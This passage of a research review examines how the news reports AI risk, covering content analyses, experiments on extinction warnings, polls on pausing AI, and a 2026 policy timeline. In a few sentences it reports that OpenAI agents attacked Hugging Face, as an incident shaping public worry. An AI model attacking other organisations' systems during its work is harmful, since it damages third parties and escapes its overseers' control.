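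This figure is rough. The search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the 31,252 articles probably had little to do with AI. GPT-4o may also have missed some effects. When the researchers read 300 random articles, 77% described some effect, good or bad, but the model found one in only 67% of the full set. An article also counts if it mentions a single harm in passing, so the share mainly about a risk must be lower.

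In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the European Commission and Parliament, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) measured the tone of 293,729 mainstream articles published around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. They collected the articles using search terms in more than 30 languages. Their software rated fewer than 30% of the articles as negative, and positive articles were the largest group throughout. Some of the negative headlines were about start-ups going bankrupt, so a negative rating doesn't necessarily mean that an article warned about AI.

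For the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), human coders rated 47% of 498 articles as positive and 32% as neutral. The articles were all about AI in Danish companies, a subject that probably attracts more good news than AI in general.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by the media-measurement firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles that 500 large outlets in 45 markets published from January to June 2026. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. Risks made up 33% of all mentions of AI's risks and opportunities, up from 28%.

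Coverage may well have become more critical in those months, which included a war that drew attention to AI's military uses and a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But the samples for the two years differ. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), the 2025 count used 12,000 articles from 37 markets, so the added markets could explain part of the change. CARMA also doesn't explain how it coded the articles, and its customers are companies that want public relations advice.

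The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors media reports of incidents in which AI goes wrong. It writes that these incidents seem to be getting more attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

### Which risks lead

Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 36,793 harmful effects into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The overall shares below come from adding their counts for the six countries, and they total more than 100% because one article can mention several risks.

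| Risk | Share of the 12,385 articles | Highest country | Lowest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | South Africa, 45% | Israel, 25% |
| Malicious use | 33% | Australia, 39% | United States, 31% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | Israel, 26% | India, 16% |
| Unsafe, failing or limited AI systems | 19% | Israel, 21% | Australia, 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Australia, 22% | Israel, 15% |
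| Privacy and security | 15% | Israel, 19% | United States, 14% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9% | United Kingdom, 11% | Israel, 6% |

Socioeconomic harm leads partly because the category is so broad. It includes job losses, inequality, concentrated power, pollution, weak regulation and competition between AI developers. GPT-4o should therefore have classified a story about labs racing each other as socioeconomic harm, even if the story's point was that the race could end in disaster.

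Still, other studies also find that economic themes are prominent. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) reports that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal discussed societal and economic impacts most often. In the European study by Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, articles most often presented generative AI as an economic or policy matter. Sanchis reports that job losses ranked first, at 20%, among the reasons the media gave for distrusting AI in the first half of 2026, just ahead of misinformation and cybercrime.

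### Differences by country and politics

The differences between countries in the table may reflect differences between a few publications. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the 266 Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the 206 South African ones. American outlets supplied almost two-thirds of all the articles, so the overall shares mostly reflect their coverage. The differences between countries on privacy and security were small enough to be due to chance.

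Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use of AI appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36% of those from left-wing outlets. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36% and 25%.

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but the two sides meant different things by it. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. An American who hears that the media worry about biased AI could therefore agree but have the opposite bias in mind.

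A handful of websites also shape these results. Hot Air and NewsBusters, which exists mainly to accuse other media of liberal bias, supplied more than half of the right-wing articles. Forbes and Fortune supplied about four-fifths of the articles from outlets rated right of centre. This group mentioned socioeconomic harm most often, in 40% of its articles, compared with 26% for the right-wing group. That gap may have more to do with Forbes and Fortune being business magazines than with politics.

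### Loss of control and extinction

The seven categories can't show how often the news mentions losing control of AI, because the category for unsafe systems includes AI that pursues its own goals along with AI that makes ordinary mistakes and the question of whether AI systems deserve rights.

An earlier version of the study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), did have a separate category for existential risk, which covered human extinction, loss of control and AI that acts against human interests. It covered the same period and used much the same method, but it included 27 countries and used a different classification. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all AI articles in the sample. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. Right-wing outlets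 mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

This figure is low for a sample that includes all of 2023, the year of the open letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. It is also less reliable than the figures in the table, because GPT-4o's labels matched human coders' labels much less often under the older classification. Allaham and colleagues kept the existential risk category because the model had found at least 70% of the cases that people had found, but in some of the categories they kept, more than a third of the model's labels were wrong. Missed cases and false labels partly cancel out, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

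Fear of losing control of AI was also rare in older news. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and paid online workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, although the share of AI articles expressing this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

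Sanchis reports that AI operating "beyond meaningful human oversight" was the leading risk in the media in 2025, but that cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. AI operating without such oversight made up 13% of the reasons for distrust. This is much more than 3%, but the category is also much wider. It would include a welfare office that lets software reject claims without checking them. CARMA tracked "AI as an existential threat" as a separate theme, and it wasn't among the four most common.

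Existential fears can also appear in stories about other subjects. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three. Researchers who code articles for mentions of existential risk have to decide whether such comparisons count.

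All these counts end before September 2026, when extinction became a much bigger story. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views on X after he accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The share of coverage about extinction probably rose that month, but nobody seems to have published a count.

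### Who gets quoted

In 2018 the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Most articles were tied to industry concerns, such as a new product, and more sources came from industry than from any other group. The coverage often repeated companies' claims about the value of their technology and included little about how governments or the public might respond to it.

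Industry is still the main source of commentary in AI coverage. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* describes an analysis of everyone mentioned or quoted in a sample of New York Times AI articles from January to March 2024. The analysis found that people from technology companies had a disproportionate influence. In the 2026 articles that Sanchis analysed, chief executives made up 30% of the commentators, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22%, academics 14%, campaign groups and think tanks 3%, and trade unions 1%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the summary of Sanchis's report gives chief executives "almost half" of the voices, not 30%.

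The tone seems to have become more careful since 2018. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading American newspapers, found that they tended to be cautious and to write more about current uses of AI than speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only the developers or sellers of an AI tool discussed it, which suggests that outside voices make coverage less positive. Governments have probably become more prominent too, judging by the 22% for regulators. But the studies covered different countries and outlets and used different rules, so they can't show exactly how much has changed.

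In stories about a possible pause, the company often gives the warning, and outsiders, such as the analysts in Wheatley's SiliconANGLE article, doubt it. Dario Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, according to CARMA, which attributes the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government. Researchers usually worry that industry sources make coverage too favourable, but coverage with many industry voices can also contain more talk of danger. It still leaves companies to decide which dangers the public hears about.

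### Where the counts go wrong

Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 300 harmful effects that people had sorted into the seven categories. It scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false labels lower the score. In the earlier version it scored 0.60, and about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong rather than debatable. The OECD's incident monitor also uses GPT-4o, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of risk, both projects could make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weak evidence that their results are accurate.

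Human coding has problems too, because the count depends on how many coders must agree. Fast and Horvitz had three workers read each paragraph and counted a fear as present if any one of them saw it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, it found every known case, but about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the wrong labels but missed 41% of the cases. It would have cut the count for the same articles roughly in half.

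Searching only in English leaves out much of what people read in countries such as India and South Africa. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports about AI failures, reports in other languages matter for recording scams because scams often imitate someone local people trust. But searching in many languages can introduce errors. In the European study of *generative* AI, one of the Greek search terms means simply "artificial intelligence", which probably explains why a leading topic for May 2023 was Greece's use of AI to detect undeclared swimming pools.

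The country labels aren't fully reliable either. Allaham and colleagues' list of American websites includes CNA, which is based in Singapore, and The Economist, which is based in London. CNA supplied about a quarter of the articles from the outlets on that list that were rated least biased. The researchers also managed to download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or registration, so their results describe free news better than paid news.

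Article counts also give a front-page story the same weight as one that hardly anyone opened, and they leave out other places where people hear about AI. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about chatbots and similar systems in health. TikTok and Reddit users were less likely than professional writers to mention risks. Someone who gets most of their information from those two platforms may see even fewer warnings than the newspaper counts suggest.

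### Comparing headlines with their sources

None of these content analyses checks whether a headline matches its source. The coders record an article's subject, tone or speakers, which they can do correctly even when the article is false. If one outlet reports that Anthropic wants a freeze and another reports that it wants the option to pause, coders could assign both stories the same category and tone.

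The research closest to this topic examines how journalists describe AI itself. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles published by 15 English-language outlets between 2022 and 2024, and looks for wording that attributes human-like thought to AI systems. Such wording was present but not dominant, and it varied more by outlet than by region. This method can show that a description of AI is misleading, but not that a reporter has misquoted a company.

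Sumner and colleagues could check each health story against its press release and research paper. Many AI stories have no single source, but stories about a lab's post do. A researcher could list every statement the leading labs made about slowing down over a year or two, collect all the headlines about each one from a news database, and have two people separately compare every headline with the original statement. That would show how often the press misstates what labs say, which the nineteen June headlines can't.

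## How coverage affects public opinion about AI risk

Researchers have three main ways to study how news affects opinion. One is the survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups shows that the texts affected the answers, at least for a few minutes and among people who agreed to read them.

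In a before-and-after survey, people answer the same questions before and after a talk or an article. This can show that their answers changed, but without a similar group that had neither, it is harder to be sure why. Polls over time track a whole population in ordinary life, where people skim headlines and forget them. But many things happen between two polls, so a change in the figures could have several causes.

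### The distraction argument

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, even an accurate headline about losing control of AI could distract people from existing harms.

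*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into two steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype and investment then distract people from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the investment may then have made people worry about extinction. More investment also doesn't have to reduce concern about bias. But the paper acknowledges that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

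Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, run in February, May and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were American except for 1,500 in Britain, and nobody took part twice.

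In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated statements about what AI might cause.

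The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed those ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look convincing by luck, so they also corrected their results for this. "Unclear" marks a difference that, after the correction, could easily be due to chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
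| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.25 points, the same as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not changed their answers. Hoes and Gilardi also asked this question on a ten-point scale in June and found a rise of 0.31, but this result was unclear after the correction.

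The best evidence for distraction is the 0.42 drop in May, when people who had read about catastrophes thought immediate harms would matter less. But the drop didn't recur in June, when the experiment had 1,800 more participants. The other ratings of immediate harm either rose or didn't change. June participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

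The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarize as a lack of *consistent* evidence for distraction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* turned this into the statement that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes was more careful, saying only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

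The experiments also can't show whether institutions get distracted. A reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a regulator with ten employees has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the distraction argument as still contested. It takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

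### Longer texts and campaign messages

Reading several articles about catastrophe can also change people's views, as Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' perceptions. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online and surveyed them before and after they read a packet of three articles. The final sample was 815 people, after the researchers removed those who did badly on a reading test.

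The human terms made little or no difference. But 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse, and they had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

The result about society is stronger. The data fitted a change in this view about 147,000 times better than no change, compared with about 37 times for safety testing. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions themselves could explain some of the shift. The evidence was too weak to say whether views had changed on whether people might lose control of AI, a subject close to the packet's theme.

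Campaigners have tested which warnings would make people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. They found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and those about existential risk the least.

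This is compatible with the Zurich experiments, because a headline about extinction can make someone a little more worried while a message about their job gives them a better reason to sign a petition. One of the six themes also had to rank last, even if all of them would persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral, since they want to mobilise the public and argue for talking about everyday harms instead of extinction, but their method gave every message the same chance.

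In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions as they listened. It concluded in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that the most effective story begins with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophes. Focus groups can show which phrases people dislike, but without a comparison group they can't show how much a message changes opinion.

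None of these researchers tested a headline about pausing AI or told some participants that a warning came from an AI company. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) did neither. Their experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy examined beliefs about AI's economic effects. There is therefore no direct evidence on how a headline about a pause affects opinion, or whether a warning is more convincing from a university than from a lab.

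The source of a warning about AI could affect how readers respond to it, because many people distrust AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% think rules drafted by the industry are mainly for the companies' benefit, while 9% think they are mainly to protect the public. Readers with these views may dismiss a lab's warning as marketing, or they may find it more convincing than a campaigner's because a company wouldn't normally criticize its own product. Researchers could test this by showing people headlines that differ only in the name of the source.

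### The survey at a Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of AI smarter than people. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for the 89 of about 180 attendees whose before and after answers they could match.

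The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies could carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer moved up one bracket, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each bracket, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and six a lower one.

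Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments could make people feel that they had known less than they thought.

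The survey had no control group, but this matters less than it would in a survey lasting months, since little else could have changed so many minds in about an hour. The bigger problem is that people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that the survey was anonymous, which would reduce it but not remove it. They also can't tell whether the changes lasted a week.

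The audience was also very different from the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. Opinion may have changed since those surveys, but people who attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title are probably more worried about AI than most people, or at least more interested in it. Four of the 89 were undergraduates.

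The survey shows that hearing an hour of arguments can raise estimates of AI risk among people who chose to attend the talk. That result can't be used to estimate the effect of news coverage, because people spend only a few seconds on a headline and mostly didn't seek it out.

### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have found majorities in favour of slowing AI since at least 2023, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the alternative each question offers. The table compares questions reported by Public Citizen (an advocacy group that collects polls), Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

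| Date | Reported by | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Public Citizen | Whether they preferred slowing down AI development | 72% preferred it |
| May 2025 | Axios | Companies creating AI "slowly" and getting it right the first time, or "quickly" at the price of mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | Favouring or opposing "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
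| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

The last two rows come from the same 1,007 likely voters, whom the AI Policy Institute surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation. Many who chose the ban over no regulation apparently did so because they wanted some control over AI and the ban was the only kind offered. The headline "63% of voters want a ban" would misstate this result because it leaves out the alternative. An accurate headline would be "63% of voters prefer a ban to no regulation".

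The institute's phrase "an outright ban" is also misleading, since the proposal was for a pause that would end once research had proved the systems safe. Some people who would accept a pause may have rejected the proposal because of the word "ban".

Verasight's question begins with "Some experts have proposed", which lends the idea of a pause authority, and ends with the pause lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". Someone who cares only about the regulations could easily answer yes. The Axios question makes the fast option sound careless by linking it to mistakes.

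Pollsters can also ask whether people would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. Gallup found that 80% of Americans want the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if that slows development, while only 9% would reduce the rules to go faster. This is good evidence that people will accept a slower pace for the sake of safety, but it doesn't show that they want a pause, since governments can keep safety rules without anyone stopping development. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it", which fits the choice of standards over a ban in June.

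None of these questions covers Anthropic's June proposal to build a way of checking whether labs have stopped, so that a pause becomes possible. The closest items, both from the AI Policy Institute's survey, are a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and coordination with allies on AI standards. The off switch had 86% support, but it would turn off a particular system, and labs could go on training others. Coordination on standards, which is nearer to the work a verified pause would need, had 55% in favour and 26% against. A pollster who asked only about the off switch would conclude that almost everyone wants a way to stop AI development, although people are much less united about the international cooperation that would require.

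### Did opinion move in June or September?

Most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast before Anthropic published its post on 4 June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put it at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

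The next comparable figure comes from late September, after Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei had published their essays about slowing down and the debate about extinction had spread well beyond specialists. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly.

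The three polls can't show whether support for slowing AI rose, fell or stayed the same after the coverage, because people weren't asked the same question before and after it. The results of 63%, 71% and 64% give no sign that the coverage increased support, but the polls used different methods. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. If those people had given an opinion in the same proportions as everyone else, Pew's figure would have been 75%, and the September result would look like a fall.

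Coverage could have changed the minds of several million people without any of these pollsters being able to detect it, even with a good series of polls. Suppose one adult in five noticed the June headlines, and one in ten of those changed their answer from "about right" to "too fast". The national figure for "too fast" would rise by two points, but a difference of up to about four points between two polls the size of the September one could be chance.

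Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026 in the annual Bentley-Gallup survey. Attitudes had improved in the two years before that, according to Gallup (2026). The rise is large enough to take seriously, but a yearly survey can't show which month it happened in.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The June coverage is an unlikely cause, since it would have had to worry Democrats and reassure Republicans. The change of president in January 2025 is a more plausible one, especially because Donald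 Trump has opposed slowing AI down.

If a future poll shows a jump in 2026, the headlines will be only one possible explanation. Concern about jobs is another obvious one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a truck driver in Minnesota who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks that can run day and night. Nearly eight in ten people in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Someone like the truck driver can want AI to slow down without having heard of a lab's proposal. Data centres could also contribute, since they had become an issue in major political races by October.

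The effect of AI incidents on public opinion is harder to separate from the effect of coverage. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by the time Engagious tested its messages that summer, so the attack came between the June post and the September essays. Most people could learn about it only through the news, but they would still be worried by what the agents did, and accurate headlines would have worried them too. Readers could also learn about the attack and Amodei's September essay from the same story, because the essay cited the attack.

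Using AI could improve or worsen people's opinion of it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it got worse. This doesn't prove that using AI worsens people's views, because the people who started using it may not be the ones whose views changed. Poll results for younger adults are especially mixed. In Quinnipiac's poll they were the most pessimistic about jobs, while CBS News (2026) found in May that they were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. The AI Policy Institute found them the least concerned about AI overall, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

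In a better test, the same people would answer the same questions every week and report what they had read and whether they used AI at work. Researchers could then check whether people who saw the June headlines changed their answers more than those who didn't. Some doubt would remain, because people who follow AI news differ in other ways from people who don't.

### Needless alarm and indifference

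Some critics worry that coverage frightens people about unlikely disasters, while some campaigners complain that years of warnings have had hardly any effect. Both groups can find support in the surveys, partly because people can be worried without caring enough to act.

People who fear needless alarm can cite the gap between how experts and the public see AI's risks. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to judge short descriptions of what AI might do, such as creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. They also thought the developments were more likely, so higher expectations of AI don't explain the public's greater worry.

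This gap doesn't show that the public is wrong. Experts may know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and they are less likely to lose their jobs to it than many of the people they disagree with. The gap also doesn't show that the news caused it, because Brauner and colleagues didn't test the effect of any news story.

It is also hard to say how much alarm would be too much. In a 2023 survey, AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. A YouGov poll that year, cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), found that 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. These figures are compatible, because a person can reasonably be concerned about a 5% chance of dying. The Harvard audience's median bracket of 60–80% is far above the specialists' estimate, but those people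 had come because the subject interested them and had just spent an hour hearing about the danger.

Experiments so far have found small effects, nothing like panic. The catastrophe headlines moved answers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale among people who had just read five of them in a row. Repeated exposure over months could have a larger effect, or people could get used to the warnings. The Zurich experiments can't show which, because nobody took part more than once.

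The case that the public is indifferent to AI risk rests on how low AI ranks among people's worries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 open letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed it, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

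They offer three explanations from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These tendencies are well known, but the message test didn't measure any of them, so it can't show which one made the extinction messages do badly. Search data is also a rough guide to concern, because someone who has just read an article about extinction may have no reason to search for the term.

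The evidence for indifference is also dated, since it comes from 2025, before the extinction debate of September 2026. In June 2026, 74% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, but that prediction doesn't mean they would base their own votes on it. By late September, about eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though people can rate many things this highly when they don't have to choose between them.

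Worried people may also do little because they see nobody to support. In the same September poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

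## Whether coverage moves policymakers

News coverage can influence officials in at least three ways. It can make AI a higher priority for them, so that a committee holds a hearing on AI instead of something else. It can change what voters ask for. It can also give officials a quotation to use. For instance, a senator who wants to stop AI development could tell colleagues that even the companies agree.

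A misstated headline would probably do the most harm when policymakers quote it. "Anthropic calls for global pause" may raise AI on the political agenda no more than an accurate headline would, but a senator who repeats it is basing an argument on a false claim.

Officials also learn about AI from company lobbyists, and some governments test models themselves. Lobbying and testing explain several decisions in 2026 at least as well as news coverage does.

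### Choosing publication dates at random

It is usually hard to tell whether news changes what people discuss, since outlets also write about what people are already discussing. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) dealt with this by recruiting 48 mostly small news outlets to publish articles on randomly chosen dates. Only 33 of them took part in the main experiments, and the rest took part only in trial runs.

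For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. Between two and five outlets agreed on a subject within that area and wrote articles about it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, randomly picked one for publication, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

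Posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect disappeared by about the sixth. Over the week, people wrote about 13,166 extra posts, an increase of about 10% compared with the week's total. The researchers report an increase of 62.7% because they compare the week's extra posts with an average day's total. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' point of view.

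This is strong evidence that a few small outlets can get people talking about a subject. King and colleagues argue that officials respond to what the public says, but they didn't test whether any official changed a vote or any committee scheduled a hearing. The effect on public discussion also faded within a week, while a bill can take months or years to pass.

The 11 policy areas didn't include AI, and the design excluded breaking news, so a story like the one about Anthropic's post might have a different effect. A large outlet might have more influence. The researchers looked informally at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water and found that discussion of water quality more than tripled for a day. They hadn't randomised that story's timing, so something else may have contributed.

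### From news to legislation

In *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018) call framing "a causal precursor" to American federal legislation. They also report that the volume of news about a subject predicts legislation. They use a Granger test, which checks whether past data on one thing improves forecasts of another.

Prediction doesn't establish a cause. An oil spill could lead to a month of news and then a new law even if no legislator read a newspaper, because the spill itself would worry them. The method therefore doesn't support the word "causal" in the title.

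There is even less research on AI coverage and legislatures. In 2024, *Setting the AI Agenda* described agenda-setting research on technology and AI as "limited". It cites a study of Canada whose authors think that groups with an interest in AI "froze out" controversies to promote the industry as a national priority. If they are right, policy goals can also shape the public debate.

Congress was paying more attention to AI well before the pause debate. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation that mentioned AI in the Congress of 2019 and 2020, along with 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service reports. The combined total was more than three times the previous Congress's. That Congress ended before ChatGPT was released and more than two years before the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

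These counts don't show whether news coverage caused the increase. A researcher could compare monthly counts of AI news and congressional activity since 2023 while allowing for major model releases and incidents, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

### What officials had done before the June post

Dates can't prove that coverage caused a policy, but they can rule it out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could coverage of Anthropic's June post have caused it? |
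|---|---|---|
| 29 January | The House of Lords debates a moratorium on superintelligence | No, the debate came first |
| 25 March | Two members of Congress announce a bill to halt AI data centres | No, the announcement came first |
| 13 May | Senator Jim Banks writes to the administration about AI that can improve AI | No, the letter came first |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI models | No, he signed it two days before the post |
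| **4 June** | **Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*** | |
| June | Two House members release a 269-page draft bill | Unlikely, given how long such a draft takes to write |
| 12 June | The government restricts two Anthropic models | Unlikely, since a security flaw prompted it |
| 10 August | Senator Bernie Sanders asks three companies to pause | Possibly in part |
| 3 September | Sanders and a House member announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Possibly in part |
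| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Possibly in part |
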